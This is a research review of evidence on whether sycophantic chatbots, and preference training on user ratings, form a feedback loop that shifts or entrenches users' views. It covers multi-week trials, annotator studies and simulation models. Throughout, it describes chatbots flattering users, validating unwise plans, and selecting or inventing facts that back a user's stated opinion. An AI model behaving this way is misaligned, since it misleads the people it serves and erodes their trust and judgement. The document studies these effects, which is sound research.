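In a three-week trial, people who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot became slightly more inclined to ask it for advice, and slightly less satisfied with their social lives, than people who used a neutral one. They did not become more certain of their views or less humble about them. In other trials, some effects grew and others faded, but the researchers mostly measured how people felt about chatbots and have not reported effects on political opinions.

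### How could small effects add up?

The effect of one conversation fades, but the next conversation may renew it. Suppose each conversation pushes someone's opinion 1 point further, and half of the accumulated shift disappears before the next one. Right after each conversation, the total shift is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it never passes 2. In general, if each conversation adds $e$ and a fraction $\rho$ of the earlier shift survives until then, the shift after $n$ conversations is

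$$S_n = \rho S_{n-1} + e,$$

which levels off at $e/(1-\rho)$. If nothing fades, 12 conversations produce a shift of 12 points. If people get used to the chatbot, $e$ shrinks, and the shift can fall even while they keep talking with it.

All of this can happen with a chatbot that never changes. In the loop, retraining would make each version of the chatbot more agreeable than the last, so $e$ would grow. A trial with a fixed chatbot therefore measures only the effects of repeated exposure. To observe a closed loop, researchers would also have to train the chatbot on the participants' ratings and give them the new version.

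### What did three weeks of sycophancy change?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. The team used one version of GPT-4o throughout to compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-4o tends to affirm people even when it isn't instructed to, so the team added a second step to remove any remaining praise or validation from the neutral answers.

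The first study asked 228 people what support they wanted from a chatbot or from someone close to them. They wanted much more understanding and care from people (Cohen's d = 0.77), and more validation (d = 0.64), but about the same amount of information from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem of their own with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one gave it higher ratings for care (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73) than the other group gave theirs, but not for information. Care and validation were also what people in the first study wanted more from someone close to them than from a chatbot.

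In the third study, 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot about a problem and then imagined raising it with a friend, relative or partner. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

In the fourth study, the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. The chatbot groups had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In each, the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, so uncritical support could do harm.

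The sycophantic group was less inclined than the neutral group to take personal problems to friends and family instead of their chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). If these inclinations follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group leaned towards the chatbot more than about 58% of the neutral group did. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks but did not build up.

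Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although the two groups spent about as much time with other people. The researchers suspect that people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied because they compared their friends and family with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis supported this explanation but could not prove it, because the researchers did not control how well understood people felt.

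Users in both groups did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. This feeling grew faster in the group with the sycophantic chatbot.

### What stayed the same?

After three weeks, intellectual humility (broadly, a readiness to accept that one may be wrong) was almost the same in the sycophantic and neutral groups (d = 0.01). The two groups also rated themselves about equally against the average person (d = 0.06). The sycophantic group rated themselves slightly higher against specific people they knew, but the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.11, p = 0.08).

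People's certainty about their perspective stayed flat or declined slightly over the 12 conversations. They were more certain after talking with the sycophantic chatbot than after the challenging one, but no more certain than after the neutral one.

Among the trial's measures, certainty is the closest to entrenchment, and intellectual humility is the closest to the openness that individual narrowing would reduce. Neither measure showed any sign that sycophancy was narrowing people's views, but with roughly 340 people per group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

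In the gun control experiment, a single sycophantic chat made people more certain, but the comparison group had talked about pets. Discussing an issue with any chatbot may increase certainty about it, as Conlon and Schwardmann found for decisions. If so, the difference would have been smaller had the comparison group discussed gun control with a neutral chatbot.

The choice of comparison may also explain why one study found no effect on blame. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the sycophantic chatbot had lowered social satisfaction by turning people against those they were in conflict with. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues found large effects on people's belief that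 they were in the right, but they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one and asked different questions.

### Why did people choose the sycophantic chatbot?

In the fifth study, 500 people exchanged three turns with each of the three chatbots, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

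If people rate chatbots the way they made these choices, training on ratings will reward a chatbot for making people feel understood. Over the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood but did not become surer of their views.

### What did the trial leave out?

Ibrahim and colleagues used the same model and instructions for three weeks, cleared the chatbot's memory after every conversation, and did not train the model on participants' ratings. The trial therefore tested the third link of the loop under repeated exposure. It could not show whether training on those ratings would have made the next version more sycophantic, or whether that version would have affected participants more.

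Under these conditions, the loop could exist even if the effect doesn't grow over time, since each version's effect could level off and still be larger than the previous version's. Growth wouldn't establish the loop, because it could come entirely from people spending more time with an unchanged chatbot.

The topic also matters. A person who doesn't become surer about neglecting their sleep might still become surer of their views on immigration, especially if they already care about the issue and the chatbot gives them arguments for their side.

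Memory may matter less, at least for how people feel about a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version used summaries of earlier conversations, another used a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups.

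The survey-based version differed from the others in one respect. Over the five days, users of the other versions became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but users of the survey-based version did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a lot of information about its user may feel more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend. They did not test whether memory changes a chatbot's effect on political or moral beliefs.

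### Which effects grew in longer trials?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed British adults through four weeks of short conversations with a chatbot, one every weekday. Of the 2,028 who signed up, 1,996 completed at least one conversation. The researchers made the chatbot warmer or colder by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of their own, behavior the researchers call relationship-seeking.

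Warmth of this kind is different from sycophancy, but the two increased together. The model scored 36.9% on a sycophancy test at the coldest setting the researchers tried and 88.6% at the warmest. Participants encountered a somewhat narrower range of settings.

At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But their sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased over the month, and it increased faster with warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

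In a 28-day trial run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (The survey asked about each separately, so people could choose both.) Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to discuss anything, but did not rise among those assigned impersonal topics.

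Shi and colleagues asked about that change only at the start and end of the month, so it may have developed sooner. In their shorter experiments, people discussed an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Of those who talked with the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked with the stranger.

In the 28-day trial, people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end. But the researchers did not assign different amounts of validation, and people who were already warming to AI may have told it more about their feelings.

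| Outcome | Trial | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Grew |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Declined |
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | Grew |
| Extra appeal of a warm chatbot | Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Faded |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Grew |
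| Effect of sycophancy on where people seek advice | Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Appeared early and held |
| Certainty about one's own perspective | Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Flat or slightly down |
| Choosing AI for personal issues | Shi and colleagues, 4 weeks | Higher at the end, path unknown |

The conflicting results on feeling understood could have several causes. Half of the British participants debated government policy instead of their own problems, and their chatbot ran on a different model, Llama 3.1. The British measure also combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the chatbot.

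Repeated use did seem to matter for one belief. After four weeks, people who had used warm versions were more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious than people who had used cold ones, by 4.93 points out of 100, though most still thought they are not. In a parallel study of 1,506 other people who had a single session, the difference was 0.88 points and not significant. However, Kirk and colleagues asked the single-session group about consciousness around a month later, so the session may have shifted their belief temporarily.

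Two other papers examine social and emotional outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, reports on loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use in the same 28-day trial, so it is not independent evidence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compares using Replika, a companion chatbot, with playing word games, and measures outcomes such as loneliness and self-esteem.

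### Could dropout or habituation distort the results?

People who dislike a chatbot may leave a trial early, which can make an effect appear to grow. Suppose 50 people rate how well a chatbot understands them at 3, another 50 rate it at 5, and nobody changes their rating. If half of the first group leaves, the average rises from 4 to about 4.3.

In the three-week trial, 84.3% of people in the chatbot groups completed all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between those groups. Ibrahim and colleagues used a statistical model that tracks change within each person, which reduces the bias that dropout can cause. The results could still be biased if the recorded data don't account for all the differences between those who left and those who stayed.

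The 28-day ChatGPT trial lost far more people. It enrolled 2,539, but the analysis included only 981. Most of the others were excluded because they missed surveys or daily tasks. Shi and colleagues compared the same 981 people at the start and end, so dropout cannot have created the rise in preference for AI. But the result comes from people willing to keep using a chatbot every day, who may also be more likely to come to prefer AI.

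Trials also differ from ordinary use because participants are paid, which keeps people talking with a chatbot they might otherwise have abandoned. This helps researchers see habituation, the gradual loss of a response to something familiar. Outside a trial, bored users may leave, and the ratings from those who stay will still look good.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences collected in single conversations, as in typical preference training, overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. The appeal of sycophancy may fade more slowly than that of warmth. In the three-week trial, people continued to find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and to feel better after using it.

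### Do people hear other views elsewhere?

Between conversations with a chatbot, a friend may object to a plan that the chatbot has just endorsed. A three-week trial can capture the effect of such objections, unlike experiments that measure beliefs right after a chat. These objections may be one reason why intellectual humility did not fall. The sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, so its members had as many opportunities to hear a different opinion.

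They would benefit less from those opportunities if they stopped raising their problems. The third study suggests they might, since people felt they had already talked enough after one sycophantic conversation. The shift towards AI in the ChatGPT trial suggests the same. Both results are based on what people said they felt or would do, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody tracked whom their participants actually turned to.

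Long trials are also harder to interpret because participants can get advice elsewhere. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* warns that people in a control group may use chatbots on their own, while people given a chatbot may neglect it. Either would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

### What about political opinions?

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and Widmer (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and the algorithmic feed shifted their political opinions. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result may not apply to other platforms, let alone to chatbots.

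Some chatbot studies cover several weeks but test only whether an earlier influence lasts. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested 124 people's moral judgements in three waves, with a two-week interval to check for lasting effects. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter on support for Ukraine, in which a chatbot designed to reduce polarisation still had an effect a month later, though a weaker one. The control group used a chatbot that confirmed people's views, and that confirmation could explain part of the difference between the groups.

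The four-week British trial came closer to testing repeated political conversations. Half the participants discussed government policies, and Kirk and colleagues recorded their support for each policy before and after the conversation. Their paper is mainly about attachment and well-being and does not report how support changed. The chatbot also argued for the policy regardless of the participant's opinion, so the data would show the effects of repeated persuasion rather than repeated agreement.

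A field trial in Benin, registered as *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, was designed to track participants' political views during everyday chatbot use. The plan was to pay for their access to chatbots from 2 April to 15 May 2026 and let them use the chatbots as much as they wished. Its outcomes include policy positions, beliefs about political issues and voting. Such a trial can show whether six weeks of access changes opinions, but researchers would also need to vary how much the chatbot agrees with people to attribute a change to sycophancy.

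## Do people whose views have shifted then rate answers differently?

This is the least tested step in the feedback loop. People who work with a biased algorithm can pick up its bias, and annotators often adopt labels that a model suggests. But no known study follows people whose opinions a chatbot has shifted and checks whether they then give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

### Can people learn a bias from an algorithm that learned it from people?

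*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment that recreated part of such a loop with a simple visual task. The researchers showed 50 people 100 grids of 12 faces, for half a second each, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the grids were sadder and half were happier, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.33% of new grids as more sad.

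The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias. When they switched 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. But when they used random answers with the same small bias towards "more sad", it classified every grid as more sad. Random answers contain no other pattern to learn, so the best guess is always the more common answer. Strong optimisation in preference training can exaggerate a majority's preference in a similar way.

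Next, 50 new people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more grids, seeing the network's answer to each one after giving their own. Over six blocks of these trials, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.72% to 61.44%. They gave each of these answers before seeing the network's answer to that grid, so they weren't just copying it.

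People did not pass the bias on to each other in this way. Another 50 participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new grids themselves. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. A further 50 people who worked with the second group's answers developed no bias. Glickman and Sharot also ran two versions in which they misled participants about whether the answers came from an AI or a person.

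| Source of the answers | What the researchers told participants | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Switched when the other answer differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% → 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% → 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% → 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Person | No significant change (average 51.5%) | 11.3% |

Participants switched to a conflicting answer two to three times as often when they believed it came from an AI. The AI's stronger bias and its being labeled an AI both contributed to the bias people learned.

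In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.62 to 2.66 points. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.03 to 13.48 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally large.

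The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.36% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.20% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

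### How close is this to the loop?

In the faces experiment, the network shifted the same kind of judgement it had been trained on. A second network trained on the last group's answers would probably have been more biased than the first. But the researchers never retrained the network, and each stage used new people. The experiment therefore shows that people can influence an algorithm and that the algorithm can influence other people, but not that the effect builds up over several rounds. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

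Opinions may be harder to shift than judgements about faces. A participant who sees 12 faces for half a second has little reason to trust their own answer over an algorithm's, while someone with a view on abortion usually has reasons for it and friends who share it. The image-generator experiment tested a social belief, but participants may have treated the pictures as information about who does the job.

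A larger difference from sycophancy is that the network influenced people mainly by contradicting them. Participants changed their answer in 32.7% of the trials where it disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. A sycophantic chatbot contradicts people less, and its slant depends on the user, whereas the network's was the same for everyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a shared slant could make people's judgements more alike than that agreement could entrench the judgements they already hold.

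Participants also never rated the network's answers. Someone who has learned to see faces as sadder would presumably prefer an answer that calls a face sad, but that is a guess about the fourth link.

### Do annotators adopt a model's suggestions?

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, annotators labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about vaccines and health during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Annotators who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the researchers displayed them.

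With the suggestions, annotators found 19 excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, compared with only 4 without them. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured accuracy. The researchers scored its labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when compared with unassisted annotators and 0.79 when compared with annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its labels had not changed. A developer who trains or tests a model on assisted labels is partly using the model's own judgements.

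A model's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

In both experiments, people labelled items while seeing the model's suggestions, so the results don't show whether they would have kept to the model's view afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes the precaution of revealing the model's labels only after annotators have made their own judgement. This prevents a suggestion from influencing the judgement of that item. It may not prevent gradual learning, because Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first and became more biased over time.

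Raters who compare chatbot answers normally don't see a suggested verdict, so any shift in their views would have to come from the answers they read or from chatbots they use elsewhere.

### Can ratings change while people's views stay the same?

Users' ratings could change after a retraining round for reasons other than their beliefs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed how people expressed preferences without trying to change what they wanted. Participants learned the scoring rules of a grid-based delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes.

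There are at least two ways to judge a route. One is to add up the points it collected, which the researchers call partial return. The other is regret, which measures how far its moves fell short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the highest total a player can expect from position $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the highest total they can expect after making move $a_t$ there. In the researchers' example, winning a lottery scores higher than losing it under partial return, while buying the ticket counts as a mistake under regret.

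In groups of about 40 people, participants' choices moved towards whichever number the researchers displayed, partial return or regret. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers also moved their choices towards it, in groups of 10. When people learned the method in one game and then compared routes in another, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret takes more effort to work out.

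Changing the question's wording had a smaller effect. The researchers asked one group of nine "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path do you prefer?" The first group's choices fitted partial return slightly better. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly shift choices towards regret.

These groups were small, and the game had a known scoring system, which political conversations lack. But the results show that people with the same goal can give different ratings. If a company rewords its rating question between two rounds, it may mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in users' views.

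Raters may also adjust their ratings on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they believed these would train a system, sometimes going against their own view to teach it a norm. Users who worry about sycophancy might mark down flattering answers for the same reason, which would weaken the feedback loop.

### Do raters' preferences drift as they work?

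*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that they do. Its hypothesis is that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally. The paper reports no data, but it sets out five predictions and a plan for an audit.

The most relevant prediction is that raters prefer validation more strongly the more distressing material they have seen. Testing this would require individual raters' records, which companies keep private. The proposed pilot would instead compare the emotional style of answers from three stages of Tülu 3's training, so even a positive result wouldn't show that any rater had changed. The suspected cause of any such change is also distress rather than the chatbot's influence on raters' opinions.

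However, the paper's arithmetic applies to any cause. If a fraction $f$ of the ratings comes from people whose chance of choosing the agreeing answer has risen by $\delta$, the overall chance rises by $f\delta$. In one of the paper's invented examples, $f$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, so a choice shifts from 50–50 to 53–47. That creates a reward gap of $\ln(53/47) \approx 0.12$. Using the formula from the earlier worked example, agreement would rise from 30% to about 33% at optimisation strength 1, and to about 59% at strength 10.

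Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random differences between raters, but it doesn't remove a shift that many of them share. For example, supporters and opponents of a policy could both start giving higher ratings to answers that agree with them, even if their changes of opinion cancelled out.

A developer might not notice if ratings shifted towards agreement. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of the pairs. Swapping 16% of the pairs for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers. But swapping 10% reduced the small model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices by only 0.9 percentage points. Random swaps are different from a shift towards agreement, but the result suggests that accuracy alone is a poor way to detect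 changes in ratings.

Meta's reward models did predict later batches of ratings poorly, but differences between the conversations may explain that.

### Does choosing an answer change the rater?

Choosing between two answers might change what a person likes. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm found that after people chose between two items they had rated about equally, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. If this happens with chatbots, a user who picks a flattering answer might like flattery slightly more next time. Users could then increasingly favour agreement in their ratings, even if nobody's opinion on any topic had changed.

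In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that Brehm's design can produce this pattern even when preferences are stable. Ratings contain random error. Suppose someone's true liking is 6.5 for one poster and 5.5 for another, but they happen to rate both at 6. They will probably choose the first poster because they like it more. If they rate the posters again, their ratings will on average be 6.5 and 5.5. The chosen poster seems to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, although the person's liking hasn't changed.

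To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing, so the choice could not have caused any change between the ratings. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* reports that the ratings still moved apart in the expected direction. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, they moved about as far as when people chose after the first rating and before the second, so there was little sign that choosing itself had any effect.

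Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect, although part of the result can be recovered. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes experiments that avoid the problem Chen and Risen raised by using "blind" choices, in which participants think they are choosing but the researchers determine the outcome. Such a choice can't reveal an existing preference, yet people's preferences still shifted afterwards. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies designed to avoid the same problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. *Does choice change preferences?* lists other weaknesses of many studies in this field, including unreliable measures, choices without real consequences and deception of participants.

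Wu applied a related method to chatbot ratings. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and labelled it as the one they had chosen. They did not report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the answer they had just rejected.

Wu cites earlier experiments in which undetected swaps changed people's voting intentions and their later choices between faces. But Wu did not test whether the swaps changed how participants rated later answers. The earlier experiments also mostly concern liking for particular items. Someone who comes to like a flattering answer more because they chose it may not come to prefer flattery in general.

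### Has anyone followed the same people through retraining?

No known study has measured the same people's beliefs and ratings over several rounds of retraining. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment rated every new version of the model, but their opinions were fixed.

The longer trials with real people leave even the direction of the fourth link uncertain. Kirk and colleagues' participants gradually tired of a warm chatbot, but Ibrahim and colleagues' participants kept finding a sycophantic one more helpful than a neutral one. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure opinions and ratings in the same people and check whether those whose opinions the chatbot had shifted then favored agreement in their ratings more than the others did.

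## What do mathematical models of the whole loop predict?

Researchers have modelled chatbots and users that influence each other over many rounds. In one model, users who start out undecided become certain of opposite things. In two others, everyone ends up with the same belief or the same taste. In a fourth analysis, retraining can undo a chatbot's early mistakes. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether the chatbot tells every user the same thing, how far people trust it, and how much information comes from outside the loop. The researchers chose these assumptions instead of estimating them from real users, so the models can show how narrowing might happen but not how likely it is.

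### Can an agreeable chatbot mislead a perfectly rational user?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tried to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations. Their simulated user is rational and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In their example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and she initially puts the probability at 50%.

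In each turn, the user states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to say it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false belief. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it must make something up. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.

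A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks a true fact at random. She reasons that a fact suggesting danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (60% versus 40%), so each such claim multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she has heard $n$ more claims for danger than for safety, her odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})} = 1.5^{\,n}.$$

One claim raises her confidence in the side it supports from 50% to 60%, and a lead of five claims raises it to 88%. A lead of 11 raises it to 98.9%, and a lead of 12 raises it past 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic delusional spiral. An impartial chatbot would rarely cause one, because even in an endless conversation, the chance of the false side ever getting 12 claims ahead is $(0.4/0.6)^{12}$, or about 0.8%.

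The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 turns for each value of π, the share of replies that are sycophantic, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. When all replies were sycophantic, half the users spiralled. A chatbot like this gives users no information about vaccines, and the outcome depends on which opinion the user happens to state at the start.

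When 80% of replies were sycophantic, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood, although the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone of either. A supportive claim made the user more confident, which made her more likely to state the same opinion in the next turn and receive more support for it. To check that this feedback mattered, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every π above zero.

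### Would truthful chatbots or warnings help?

A chatbot that reports only true facts can still choose which ones to report. In this model, each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false belief, so at least one of the two does in 64% of turns ($1 - 0.6^2$). With ten facts to choose from, the chatbot could find a supporting one in more than 99% of turns.

The table shows how often a user who always states the false belief would hear a claim that supports it. Her confidence tends to grow when this rate is above 50%.

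| Sycophantic replies | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Half | 70% | 52% |
| All | 100% | 64% |

In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common but did not prevent them. Spirals were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot, even when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic.

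Chandra and colleagues then simulated a forewarned user, who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She estimates this from the conversation while also trying to work out whether vaccines are safe. Forewarned users spiralled much less often than naive ones. But when the chatbot could invent facts and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled significantly more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spiralling became less common because the sycophancy was obvious and users stopped relying on what the chatbot told them.

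Users warned about sycophancy had more trouble with a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than with one that invented facts, probably because selected truths look more like ordinary evidence. The researchers compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. They also mention two men whose delusions continued after the men began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

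This model covers only the third link of the loop, since nobody rates the answers and π never changes. If each retraining raised π, the model predicts that more of the naive users would spiral with each release. Forewarned users might be safer with a blatantly sycophantic version than with a moderately sycophantic one, at least if the chatbot invents facts.

The simulated user is also unusually easy to influence. She has no other source of information and treats every claim as new, independent evidence. A single claim moves her by 10 percentage points, whereas a whole sycophantic conversation about gun control made real people about 4 points more certain on a 100-point scale. This comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things. Her starting belief also matters. If she were already 90% sure that vaccines are safe, she would need a surplus of 17 false claims instead of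 12.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist being misled. But a real person who pays little attention to what a chatbot says would be harder to mislead than the naive user, who reasons perfectly from a mistaken belief about the chatbot.

### What if users mistake their own opinions for new evidence?

Qiu and colleagues model a chatbot that learns what its users believe and repeats it to them. One chatbot and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user makes a private measurement with some random error, then tells the chatbot their current estimate and how confident they are. The chatbot combines these reports and sends the result back to everyone.

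The users' one mistake is to treat the chatbot's estimate as independent information, although it contains their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice and report even greater confidence to the chatbot, which passes it back to them again.

Two numbers describe how much the chatbot and its users trust each other. The chatbot multiplies each user's reported confidence by $\lambda_1$ before adding it to its own, and each user multiplies the chatbot's confidence by $\lambda_2$. A value of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, 0.1 means counting a tenth of it, and 0 means ignoring it. When a piece of evidence travels from the users to the chatbot and back, its weight is therefore multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Lock-in occurs when

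$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

If the product is 1.1, an error from the first round counts about 117 times as heavily after 50 trips around the loop ($1.1^{50}$). New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't keep up with this growth, and the users settle on a wrong value with ever greater confidence. If the product is 0.9, the same error shrinks to about 0.5% of its original weight, and the new measurements win. Qiu and colleagues prove that users reach the true value if the product is at most 1 and never reach it if the product is larger. (The theorem as printed refers to users' private estimates, which always approach the truth, but it seems to mean their combined beliefs.)

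With 101 agents, the threshold lies at $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.1$, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Lock-in can therefore occur even if the chatbot and its users each discount the other by almost 90%. But this result depends on the chatbot becoming more confident as it hears from more people. If it averages its 100 users instead, each user gets a weight of $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1) = 0.01$, and the product $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ reduces to $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then occurs only if users trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves.

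| Weight the chatbot gives each of 100 users | Product if $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ | Product if $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (adds up everyone's confidence) | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.01 (averages) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Preference training seems closer to averaging raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that 70 of 100 raters prefer gets the same score advantage as one 7,000 of 10,000 prefer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, because people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows.

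In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people switched to the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements. This suggests they usually trusted their own judgement more, although switching isn't a direct measure of $\lambda_2$. Users might still trust a chatbot more than themselves on subjects they know little about.

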